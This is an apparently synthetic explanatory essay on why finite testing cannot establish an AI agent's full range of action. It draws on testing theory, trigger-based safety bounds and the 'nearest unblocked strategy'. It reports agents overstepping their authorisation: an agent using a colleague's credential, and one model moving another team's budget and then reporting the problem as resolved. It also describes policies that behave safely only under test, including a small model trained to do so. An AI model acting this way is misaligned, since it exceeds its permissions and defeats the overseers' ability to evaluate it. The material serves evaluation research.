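# Does Similar Behaviour Imply a Similar Range of Action? Testing AI Systems for Actions Nobody Anticipated

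## What it means for two systems to have the same range of action

A system's *range of action* is the set of all the actions it would take, with more than negligible probability, across the situations it could meet. People and thermostats have one too, but current interest in the idea comes from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a request, issues commands to a computer, reads the output and continues until the task ends. Testers can't observe an agent in every situation before putting it to work. They observe it in some, compare its actions with those of a trusted employee or an earlier version of the software, and then have to decide what they can infer from a match about the situations they didn't test.

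Suppose an office gives the same 1,000 requests to a human assistant and a software agent, and both handle every request identically, whether it involves booking rooms, chasing invoices or filing expense claims. Request 1,001 is another expense claim, due in the finance system by five o'clock. The system rejects both their accounts, and the administrator who could fix that has gone home. A text file in a shared folder contains a finance manager's username and password. The assistant has opened that folder a hundred times but has never thought of using the file to submit a claim. She replies that the claim will have to wait until morning, while the agent logs in as the manager and files it.

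A system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The rule is usually probabilistic and written π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. The situation includes the request, the instructions, the files and tools within reach, and everything that has happened so far in the session. *Observed behaviour* consists only of the actions the system took in the situations where someone recorded them, which in the office means 1,000 requests. The *overseer*, the person or organisation responsible for testing the system and deciding how it may be used, has the 1,000 records but wants to know the policy.

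In symbols, the range of action is the set of situation-action pairs (s, a) for which the probability π(a | s) is greater than some small threshold ε. Actions are paired with situations because deleting a file is routine after a request to delete it and alarming otherwise. The threshold must be low enough to include the rare actions an overseer fears. An agent that handles a million requests a year will take a one-in-100,000 action about ten times, but a threshold of one in a thousand would exclude that action.

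Two systems have the same range when these sets are identical. This is a weaker condition than having the same policy. If one agent uses the manager's password in 2% of such cases and another in 6%, their policies differ, but the action is in the range of both. Having the same range is a much stronger condition than matching on the tests, because it covers request 1,001 and every other request that nobody wrote down.

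The same language model can run in different software, with different instructions and different rules about when to ask permission, so the policy belongs to the whole system, not to the model alone. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials of four agent products that write and edit software, and counted how often each did more than a harmless request authorised. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. A model's clean record in one product is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

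### What a system can do and what it would do

The assistant is able to type the manager's password. She differs from the agent at request 1,001 in what she would do, and a range of action, as defined above, concerns only what a system would do.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define terms for what a system can do. An *affordance* is an action that the environment makes possible for a system, for example through a tool or a network connection. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. In their example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator,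 so the addition is a reachable capability. In the office, the agent's account was rejected, so filing the claim is outside its contextual capabilities, but the text file keeps it reachable. An overseer who checks only which accounts the agent holds will miss this. Permissions offer some control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that an organisation that has to grant an affordance can still limit how much of it the system may use, as the office could have done by locking the folder.

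Sharkey and colleagues use the word *propensity* for the "would" side, meaning a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. GPT-3.5, an early chat model, usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who tricked it with specially built prompts showed that it could produce such content. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a tester can check for a capability by asking for the behaviour and seeing whether the system produces it. A test of propensity has to make the behaviour available and useful without asking for it, and leave the choice to the system.

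A person may fail to do something because she considers it and rejects it, or because it never occurs to her. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action, and contrast it with an affordance, which exists in the environment whether or not anyone has noticed it. Someone can have an option without an affordance, for example if she plans to visit a museum tomorrow without knowing that it will be closed. The reverse is also possible, as in the case of the assistant, which has the affordance but not the option.

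Some evidence suggests which actions people leave out in this way. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) had participants read short stories about a person in difficulty, such as a driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge what that person could possibly do. Half had to answer within 1,500 milliseconds and half could take their time. The fast answers show that people treat immoral actions as impossible by default. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review work across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

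This explains the assistant well enough, but it should also worry the overseers, because they are people too and may overlook the same actions when they list the misdeeds to test for. The participants in these experiments were not writing a safety checklist, and someone who deliberately tries to imagine misconduct will surely do better than someone answering in a second and a half. Still, such a list would probably omit an improper shortcut that no decent colleague would consider.

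### Three gaps between the tests and the range

The agent's login at request 1,001 surprised its overseers for several reasons. It helps to consider them separately, because addressing one does not address the others.

In the first case, the overseers have listed every action the agent might take, including "uses someone else's password". The agent always does this when its own account fails and a password is within reach. The tests miss it only because the finance system never rejected anyone during the 1,000 requests. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it. Testers would have to deliberately make the finance system reject the agent's account, because neither another 10,000 requests of the same kind nor a longer list would reveal the behaviour.

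Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did roughly that. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and varied the circumstances. The models looked much alike as long as the official procedure worked. They completed 98.9% of the valid trials, and in 95.7% they succeeded by the official route. In the baseline condition, which forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked the official route and changed nothing else, the models took the shortcut in 37 of 210. In one of these cases, a team's cloud budget was still 500 credits short after every approved step. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's budget without the required approval and recorded the problem as resolved.

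That pair of transcripts matches the office story about as closely as an experiment can, but the researchers selected it as an illustration, and they tested each model only three times in each condition of each task. An obstacle and an available shortcut also do not always produce the behaviour. Models took 73 of the study's 86 shortcuts in three of the seven tasks. In the other four, one of which offered a privileged account that did not belong to the model, they took 13 in 960 trials.

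A shift can also be so small that a tester would hardly consider it one. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a passage spelling out what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and 0.0% of runs with it. Few users write such a passage, so a test that includes one puts the agent in a situation it will rarely encounter in actual use.

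Suppose instead that the finance system does reject the agent during the tests, the password is in the folder, the item is still on the overseers' list, and the agent takes the password in one such case out of a hundred. If the situation comes up once, the overseers will almost certainly see the agent report the problem, just as the assistant does. Taking the password is a *rare action*, a low-probability choice in a familiar situation, and detecting it requires repeated trials. An action with probability p goes unseen in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in a hundred, the chance of missing it is 90% after ten trials, 37% after a hundred, and 5% after about 300.

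Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, set up this case for coding agents. They took 100 recorded sessions of real programming work, cut each one partway through, and continued it with a second model playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. The simulated user then asked the agent to upload its work. The agent's own credential failed, but a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Across the three models tested, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions.

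Because each model went through each session only once, those figures may or may not be the rate of a rare action. Six in a hundred could mean a 6% chance in every session, or certainty in six sessions and no chance in the other ninety-four. In the second case, the action is a firm habit rather than a rare event. The habit depends on some detail of the situation, and the next step is to find that detail. Only running the same session many times would distinguish the two cases.

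Overseers can also miss the login when it happens in every trial. Suppose the tests include the rejected account, and the agent uses the manager's password each time, while the assistant telephones the manager, who files the claim herself. The overseers' form records only whether the claim arrived, whether any files disappeared and whether any email left the company, so both systems get the same marks. They behaved "identically" only according to this form, which has no entry for who used the manager's login. The agent's login is an *unanticipated action*, one that the overseers had not listed as possible or likely before it occurred. Repeating the test with the same form would not reveal it. It would help to read the agent's full log without a form, or to search for actions that should be added to the form.

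An *out-of-scope* action is one the task did not authorise, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Qu and colleagues formally define an action as overeager if it is outside the authorised set and either changes something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. Filing a claim under the manager's name qualifies because it is unauthorised and changes something, even if the overseers expected it. Conversely, an agent may find a quick and proper way to file claims that nobody had foreseen. The scoring in their benchmark does depend on foresight, though. A run counts against an agent only if it triggers at least one trap that the designers placed in the scenario, so a misdeed for which there is no trap does not count against the agent.

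The gaps tend to occur together, as they did at request 1,001 and seem to have done in several cases that developers reported in 2026. An overseer then has to create a new situation, run it many times and read the results with an open mind, and each step multiplies the work. Even then, no finite number of tests covers every situation, and mathematical proofs show how little can be inferred from them without further assumptions.

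### Cognitive uncontainability

Overseers could respond by trying harder to imagine what a system might do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article for the online reference site Arbital, is about how far that can take them. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in some domain, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable therefore depends on both the domain and the observer. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play. The same program is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not knock the board over.

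The classic source of the problem is superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would make could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, although the weaker player may be fairly confident of losing.

Yudkowsky adds that a system can be less capable than a human overall and still surprise people, if it searches a part of the space of options that humans have difficulty handling. He suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. The office agent fits it too. Using a password from a text file takes little skill, and the agent might well write worse letters than the assistant does. But if it lists the nearby files after every error and tries whatever looks relevant, it will find the password in the course of its routine,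 while the assistant stops searching long before that. So an overseer cannot infer from a system's mediocre test scores that its actions will be easy to foresee.

Narrowing the domain helps, up to a point. A human who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, and no machine will surprise him within the game. But the machine runs on a computer that can affect things outside the game. In Yudkowsky's deliberately extravagant example, a program makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. In the office example, the overseers thought the domain was just the finance system, but it also included the shared folder.

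In the cases described so far, the overseers would understand the action at once if somebody showed it to them. A *strongly* uncontainable agent, by contrast, knows facts that we do not and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful, even if we were shown them. Yudkowsky imagines people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not see why an air conditioner would work, even if they studied a sketch of it closely, because they lack the relevant facts about pressure, temperature and electricity.

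An overseer facing ordinary uncontainability only needs to get the strategy in front of a competent person, but under the strong form that person may read the plan, find nothing in it that could work, and approve it. Yudkowsky's example leaves a way out, since he specifies that nobody runs or explains the air conditioner. Running it would have convinced people in the eleventh century within minutes. A trial in a harmless setting can reveal the effect of a plan that no reader could have judged on paper, provided the effect shows up in the trial.

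How much weight the strong form deserves depends on the domain. Where people know the rules thoroughly, they can rule out some outcomes however intelligent the agent is. For example, no combination of ordinary chemical reagents turns lead into gold. People can't rule out outcomes this way for human psychology, or for a large body of software with undiscovered faults. The main reason to take the strong form seriously is historical, since people in earlier centuries also had no way to list the facts they were missing. The experiments with agents provide no example of it. Any office manager would immediately understand an agent borrowing a credential or taking from another team's budget, and the tests that miss these actions do so for more ordinary reasons.

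## What finite testing can prove about an unknown system

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out the basic limits of testing in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a sealed box that an experimenter can study only by feeding it symbols from a fixed list and reading the symbol it displays after each one. The box is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines what it displays, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. Engineers call such a device a *finite-state machine*. A turnstile is a simple example, with two states (locked and unlocked) and two inputs (a coin and a push).

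Moore proved that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given exactly the same results in that experiment but different results in some other experiment.

To prove this, let M be the machine being tested, and suppose the experimenter gives it N inputs. We can build a second machine, M′, by adding to M a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each input. M′ displays whatever M would display while the counter is at N or below, and something else once it reaches N + 1. If M has n states, M′ needs at most n(N + 2), so it is also a finite-state machine. M′ therefore produces the same results as M throughout the experiment but a different result on the next input.

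Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because each choice can depend only on earlier results, and those are the same for both machines. Restarting the machine or testing many copies of it doesn't help either, because the counter only has to run past the longest single test. Extending the experiment by one input will expose M′, but the same construction then produces another machine that changes one input later.

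In the office, N is 1,000. The agent departed from the assistant's behaviour at request 1,001 because the finance system had rejected its account, not because it was counting requests. Nobody would seriously suspect it of that, but the theorem doesn't depend on how likely such counting is. By themselves, 1,000 matching records can't rule out a change at the next request, and the same is true of the assistant's records.

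Moore also found that an experiment can destroy the information it was supposed to collect. His example has four states. A, B and C display 0, and D displays 1. Input 0 sends A to D, B to A, C to D and D to B. Input 1 sends A to C, B to C, C to D and D to B. Any two of these states respond differently to some input, but an experimenter with only one copy of the machine can't always find out where it started. If the display shows 0 at the start, the machine could be in A, B or C. Input 0 sends both A and C to D, and after that nothing can separate them. Input 1 sends both A and B to C, with the same result. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could tell A, B and C apart by trying a different input on each copy.

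Overseers of software often have a second copy, because they can save the agent and its files, run a test, restore everything and run another. They can't do this with the assistant, who will remember the first surprise. Even with software, the restore is incomplete if the agent has written to a live finance system or keeps notes outside the saved copy.

### When the number of states has a limit

The counter in M′ takes up states, so limiting the number of states limits how high it can count. It also makes the number of possible machines finite. With at most n states, k inputs and p outputs, there are at most n^(nk) × pⁿ ways to fill in the machine's table of transitions and displays, or about 10²³ for ten states, two inputs and two outputs. Moore proved that some experiment can identify such a machine, provided that every state can lead to every other and no two states behave alike. For any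 two different candidates, some sequence of inputs produces different outputs, so the experimenter can eliminate candidates until one remains. Because every state can lead to every other, no early input can make part of the machine permanently unreachable.

Engineers usually have a written design as well as the sealed box. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) uses that design in a practical testing method, now called the W-method. It checks a design with n states against the correct version, which may have up to m states and may exist only as a prose description. Testers have since used the same mathematics to check an unknown program of at most m states against a known specification of n states.

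Chow's running example is a program that prints the comments in a piece of text, meaning whatever stands between /\* and \*/. It has three inputs, namely a slash, an asterisk and any other character. Its four states are "outside a comment", "just after a slash that may open one", "inside a comment" and "inside, just after an asterisk that may close it". Each test strings together

- a route, which brings the machine to some state and then usually through one transition out of it;
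- a stretch of up to m − n further inputs, in every possible combination;
- one sequence from a short list W, chosen so that any two states of the known machine respond differently to something on the list. For the comment printer, a slash and an asterisk are enough.

The middle stretch is there to find hidden states. If the unknown machine has at most m states and the routes have already reached n different ones, at most m − n remain, and any reachable one is within m − n steps of a state already reached. Chow proved that if the two machines produce the same outputs on this finite set of tests, they do so on input sequences of any length. The proof assumes that the machines are deterministic, accept the same inputs and start from a fixed state, that every state is reachable and none is redundant, and that the unknown machine has no more than m states.

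The list W catches transitions that give the right output but lead to the wrong state. The common practice of exercising every transition once reveals wrong outputs but misses these faults, which show only in later behaviour. For example, if the office agent replies to a rejected login with the correct message but from then on opens every file it can reach in search of passwords, a tester who checks only the message would pass it.

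The number of tests grows roughly as n × |W| × k^(m−n+1), where |W| is the number of sequences on the list. One factor of k comes from trying every input in every state, and the other m − n come from the middle stretch. If the comment printer has no extra states, there are 13 routes and two sequences in W, so 26 tests are enough. Allowing for five extra states raises this to 9,464. With ten inputs instead of three, k^(m−n+1) is a million and the total exceeds nine million.

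Five extra states is also a very small allowance. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can have, so adding a 20-bit counter multiplies that number by about a million. An AI agent's state includes the whole session so far, and its inputs are text. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages ten fragments long. Agents also usually act with some randomness, which Chow's theorem excludes.

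Chow acknowledges that somebody has to estimate m by judgement, usually by looking at the design. If the estimate is one too low, the proof no longer applies, and passing the tests doesn't show that the estimate was right. So the method gives a valid inference from finitely many tests to all cases, but it relies on a fact about the inside of the machine that the tests don't establish.

### Block's lookup table

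In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a related machine to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever somebody says. In his example, programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. A judge types a remark, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the reply recorded there. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It could keep this up for the full hour, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster.

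Block's machine responds sensibly to everything within the hour, because Block needed a case in which the behaviour is right throughout and only the inner workings are wrong. It therefore isn't an example of a system that passes its tests and then misbehaves. The table is still interesting to an overseer because its entries are independent of one another. If a clerk answers nine questions about expenses correctly, we expect a correct answer to the tenth, because we assume that the same knowledge produces all the answers. In a table, somebody could replace the tenth answer with an insult without changing the other nine. After the hour, the machine does whatever the programmers specified, if they specified anything.

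Nobody could build the table. A hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can form 10³⁰⁰ sequences, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied to this objection that his argument needed only a logically possible machine, because it concerned the concept of intelligence. That's a fair reply for a philosopher, but an overseer deals with systems that fit inside computers, and this limit on size helps the overseer. A program that handles a huge variety of requests in limited memory can't have a separate entry for each, so it must use rules that cover many cases.

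But a general rule with one exception is also short. Moore's M′ is M plus a counter. "File the claim through the agent's own account, and if that fails, look for another password" is only slightly longer than the same rule without its second half. So the size objection rules out Block's table but not the office agent.

### Policies that depend on the test

Two papers from February 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI models. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats alignment, roughly a system's conformity with the intended norms across all situations, as a hidden quantity that testers try to infer from behaviour. Statisticians call a hidden quantity *identifiable* if different values always lead to different distributions of data. If two values lead to the same distribution, no amount of that kind of data can tell them apart.

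The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions, that the candidate policies may depend on some signal correlated with being under test, and that at least two candidates act identically throughout the tested interactions but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can determine which of the two policies the system has. This is because the probability of any recorded session is the product of the evaluator's probabilities for each message and the system's probabilities for each action, averaged over the signal. The two policies give the same probabilities at every step, so each possible record has the same probability under both.

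Most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that two such policies exist. Moore's counter can show that they do, if the class of candidates is rich enough. The proof doesn't need the signal, but the signal changes what testers can do about the result. Without it, they can shrink the untested region by adding situations. When a signal is present, the same request can produce one action under test and another in real use, so repeating it under test conditions doesn't help. The signal can be as simple as a standard phrase in the instructions or a telltale format, and needn't involve anything like suspicion.

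A simulation in the paper shows the size of the effect. An agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time in deployment. One policy avoids lava regardless. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the safe policy failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%.

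Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the mutual information between what the agent can observe and whether it is under test, which measures how much its observations reveal about the setting. The total variation distance between its actions in the two settings, which is the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions, is then at most √(2I). If I is zero, behaviour in the two settings is the same on average. The bound is demanding for an overseer worried about rare actions. To guarantee that no action's probability is more than 0.001 higher in deployment than in tests, I must be no more than 0.0000005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). What the agent can observe also includes the requests themselves, so if the finance system rejects accounts more often in real use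 than in testing, that difference raises I even if the agent doesn't use it.

To show that a real language model can have a conditional policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when the instructions described an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they described deployment. On new requests with the original wording of the instructions, it chose the right label every time. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In about two thirds of the 2,880 cases, it produced no valid label. In the rest, it almost always chose "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described.

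So the switch was real but depended on particular words. A tester who merely rephrased the instructions would have noticed something odd. The model also only printed labels, which is very different from changing how it acts as an agent.

### A hidden condition that is rare in tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies the problem for systems whose behaviour depends on a hidden yes-or-no condition, the trigger. A *black-box test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The trigger holds for a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of deployment inputs. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the trigger is absent, an unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one.

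A *passive* evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, watches the outputs and estimates the harm in deployment. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems will be no less than

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The second factor is the probability that the trigger never appears in m tests. The bound assumes that the evaluator has no access to deployment inputs, and that the safe and unsafe systems always give different outputs on trigger inputs.

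In the office example, suppose the finance system rejects the agent's account in one test request out of 10,000 but in one real request out of five, because the company changes its login system the week after testing. When its account is rejected, an unsafe agent always uses the manager's password, which counts as a harm of 1, and a safe agent never does. So ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90.5% chance that no rejection has occurred. The bound is (0.2 / 4) × 0.905, or about 0.045, so the evaluator's estimate must be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two agents. The actual error will be larger, because the true rates of harm are 0% and 20%, and an evaluator who has seen no rejection can do little better than guess about 10%, which is off by about ten points for either agent.

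Running more tests does help eventually, but by Srivastava's formula a 95% chance of meeting this trigger takes about 30,000 of them.

An *adaptive* evaluator chooses each input based on earlier outputs and needn't stick to the test distribution. Here Srivastava scatters the triggers over the space of inputs with a hash function, a formula that sorts inputs seemingly at random. No input is then a better guess than any other, so choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help the evaluator find triggers. After m queries, the worst-case expected error is at least (εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

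The adaptive bound contains ε where the passive one has δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as anywhere else. With the office numbers, the adaptive bound is 0.0000225, about two thousand times smaller than the passive figure. An adaptive evaluator may fail to find the triggers, but in this construction they are expected to cause harm in only one case in 10,000. That could still be intolerable if the action is grave enough, but the adaptive bound does not show that a system can look safe to an adaptive evaluator and then misbehave in a fifth of real cases.

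Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain such a gap against an adaptive evaluator. A *trapdoor one-way function* f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair (x, y), and the system misbehaves exactly when f(y) = x. If x and y are random 128-bit strings, this happens with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But someone with the key can compute a matching y for any x, so every input in deployment can be a trigger. No evaluator with realistic computing time can distinguish this system from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing.

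This result assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute f, because an evaluator who could would be able to trigger the misbehaviour by picking any y and submitting it with f(y). Finally, someone in the deployment environment must hold the key and use it. This is a reasonable model of deliberate sabotage, but it has little to do with an agent that finds a password in a shared folder because its own account has failed.

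### Do trained systems behave like the worst cases?

One objection to these proofs is that they describe machines designed to defeat the test. Training doesn't choose at random among all possible policies and may well favour simple rules. A rule that produces good behaviour everywhere seems simpler than one that produces it only under test. Srivastava concedes part of this, noting that the bounds cover worst-case classes of models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

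Santos-Grueiro answers the point about simplicity by citing the Llama experiment, in which ordinary training on a small dataset produced a conditional policy. This shows that training can produce such a policy, but the condition was deliberately included in the training data, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often training produces one unintentionally. If anything, the model's erratic behaviour when the instructions changed slightly supports the point about simplicity. The theorems need a safe and an unsafe system that behave identically outside the trigger, and this model did not meet that requirement. Real systems may also show signs during testing of what they would do elsewhere.

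Still, the reply works well against hash functions and secret keys but badly against conditions that any sensible rule might mention, such as whether the official procedure is available. Behaviour can depend on such conditions without an adversary or a complicated policy. The models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took far more shortcuts once the official route was blocked, though nobody had trained them to do so. Srivastava's own everyday examples are also of this type. A self-driving car that has rarely met snow in testing may belong to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

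In such cases the adaptive evaluator can do much better than the worst-case bound suggests. A tester who thinks of snow can drive in snow, and one who thinks of rejected accounts can reject the account in every test, which raises ε from one in 10,000 to 1. But the tester still has to think of the condition, and none of the theorems includes a variable for how difficult that is.

### The assumption that restores the inference

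If testers draw their inputs from the same distribution as real use, and the system has no other way to detect the test, then δ equals ε and clean results put a statistical limit on how often harm will occur. They don't establish that two systems have the same range of action, because an action rarer than that limit may still be in one system's range and not the other's.

Proving a match in range requires assuming that the policy depends only on features of the situation that the tests have varied. Suppose the overseers list 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the account works, whether a password is within reach and whether there is a deadline. If the agent is deterministic and its action depends on nothing else, testing all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, shows what it would do in every possible situation. If the overseers can also assume that any misconduct depends on at most two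 features at once, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of settings for every pair. If the agent is partly random, they would have to repeat each test many times.

The reduction from a million tests to eight depends entirely on the assumption. If the agent uses the password only when the account fails, the password is within reach, and the deadline is close, the eight tests may miss this behaviour. If nobody listed passwords in shared folders as a feature, even the million tests may miss it. Limiting the features serves the same purpose as Chow's limit on the number of states. Santos-Grueiro similarly notes that testers could in principle identify a policy if the candidates were severely restricted, for example to policies with no memory, but that large language models are far too flexible for this.

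Tests can refute such an assumption, because a single surprising action shows that some unlisted feature matters. But they can't confirm it, because Moore's construction always supplies a policy that depends on one more feature. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system was built and trained, or an inspection of its internal workings. The people in the assistant's office never had to think about this, because a lifetime of knowing other people let them take for granted that she would respond to roughly the things others respond to.

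## Whether a system built differently should be expected to act differently

People in the office who trust the assistant in a situation they haven't seen her in are reasoning by analogy. She has a human brain and grew up among people who praised honesty and punished theft. Most others with that background leave a colleague's password alone, so she probably will too. We reason this way even when we would never run a test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, writes that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance.

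The assistant's 1,000 routine requests add almost nothing to this confidence. Suppose every clerk who gets locked out either asks for help or takes the password, and the office knows from long experience that 98% ask. Both kinds of clerk book rooms in the same way, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, watching a clerk book rooms leaves the probability that she would ask at 98%. That probability would rise if she had once pointed out that the company had overpaid her, but only because people who do that also tend to be careful with passwords. A few observations can be enough because we already know so much about how people vary.

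For a software agent, the office has no equivalent of the 98% and no reason to think that the same habits go together. But that isn't a reason to expect the agent to act differently. A pocket calculator and a bookkeeper have very different origins, but they agree on ordinary sums because arithmetic determines the answer. They differ when the total is too long for the calculator's display and the bookkeeper keeps writing digits. A difference in origin matters most when neither the task nor the training has settled what to do.

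Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a written dialogue, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, that the right upbringing might make up for the difference in biology. He asked why an AI wouldn't internalise ethical prohibitions as most children do. He wondered whether evolution has prepared children to treat reward and punishment as moral lessons, while a mind without that preparation would comply only on the surface. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at once, along with several other things. He thought that even if as many as three of these things went exactly as they do in ordinary children, that would not be enough to save us.

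### Drives that happen to fit the training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, which the *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers don't write a system's motives into it. Developers adjust the system until its behaviour earns high reward, and any set of drives that produces such behaviour is sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the system to end up with a complicated mix of strange drives that produce approved behaviour during training and different behaviour elsewhere.

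Their favourite comparison is with natural selection, which gave people appetites for sex and rich food. For a long time, these appetites served reproduction well enough. Then, without any deception or much change in the appetites themselves, new technology such as condoms and ice cream gave people ways to follow them that no longer led to more children.

On the book's website, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* responds to readers who are reassured that today's systems rarely behave strangely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the strange cases show the systems are pursuing something other than what their developers intended. They also argue that extreme cases won't stay rare. Almost everything people eat today is extreme compared with what their ancestors could choose from, and a superintelligent system would likewise almost always face options unlike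 any in its training.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a technical reason, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises an objective that mentions only some of the variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the office agent has 480 minutes a day, spends x of them filing claims and y checking receipts, and earns reward only for x. The best plan subject to x + y ≤ 480 is x = 480 and y = 0, so it checks no receipts. They cite a theorem of linear programming that a linear objective over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner.

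In this example, the agent stops checking claims because checking brings no reward and takes time from filing, not really because the solution lies at a corner. If badly checked claims came back and had to be filed again, the agent would have a reason to check. So whether a neglected value declines depends on how it interacts with the rewarded one, which the theorem doesn't address. Carlsmith considers both Russell's remark and the appeal to linear programming insufficient as arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster.

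The rest of the book's argument concerns superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that with so many drives, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the system can always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. In their argument, the system most wants a world that humans would find worthless, and it is powerful enough to create it.

The first half of the argument applies to much simpler systems. Suppose the office agent's developers wanted it to finish the tasks it was authorised to finish, but training gave it a drive to finish tasks, authorised or not. Both aims lead to the same actions on all 1,000 requests, but to different actions at the locked account. The shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues fit this explanation, since blocking the official route made shortcuts about nine times as common. They also fit other explanations. For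 example, a system could understand the rule and care about it, but not enough to leave the task undone.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Forbidding one bad action may lead an agent to take a similar one. Suppose the overseers discover the login and train the agent never to use another person's password. If the agent is still looking for the best way to get the claim filed, it may use a browser in which the manager is still logged in, or raise the permissions on its own account. Writers on AI safety call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. A system that pursues an outcome and finds one method prohibited will choose the best method left, which tends to resemble the forbidden one because whatever made that one effective usually makes similar methods effective too.

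Let A be the set of available plans, B the set of forbidden plans, and U(a) the degree to which plan a achieves the outcome. The system chooses whichever plan in A but not in B has the highest U. Adding plans to B changes what the system may do but does not change U, so the system keeps searching for an equivalent plan that is still allowed.

Clean test results are hard to interpret because overseers can forbid only what they have seen or imagined. After each new prohibition, the agent passes the test for the forbidden action, and a growing share of its remaining misconduct consists of actions nobody has listed. Its record can therefore improve while its range of action still includes something just as bad.

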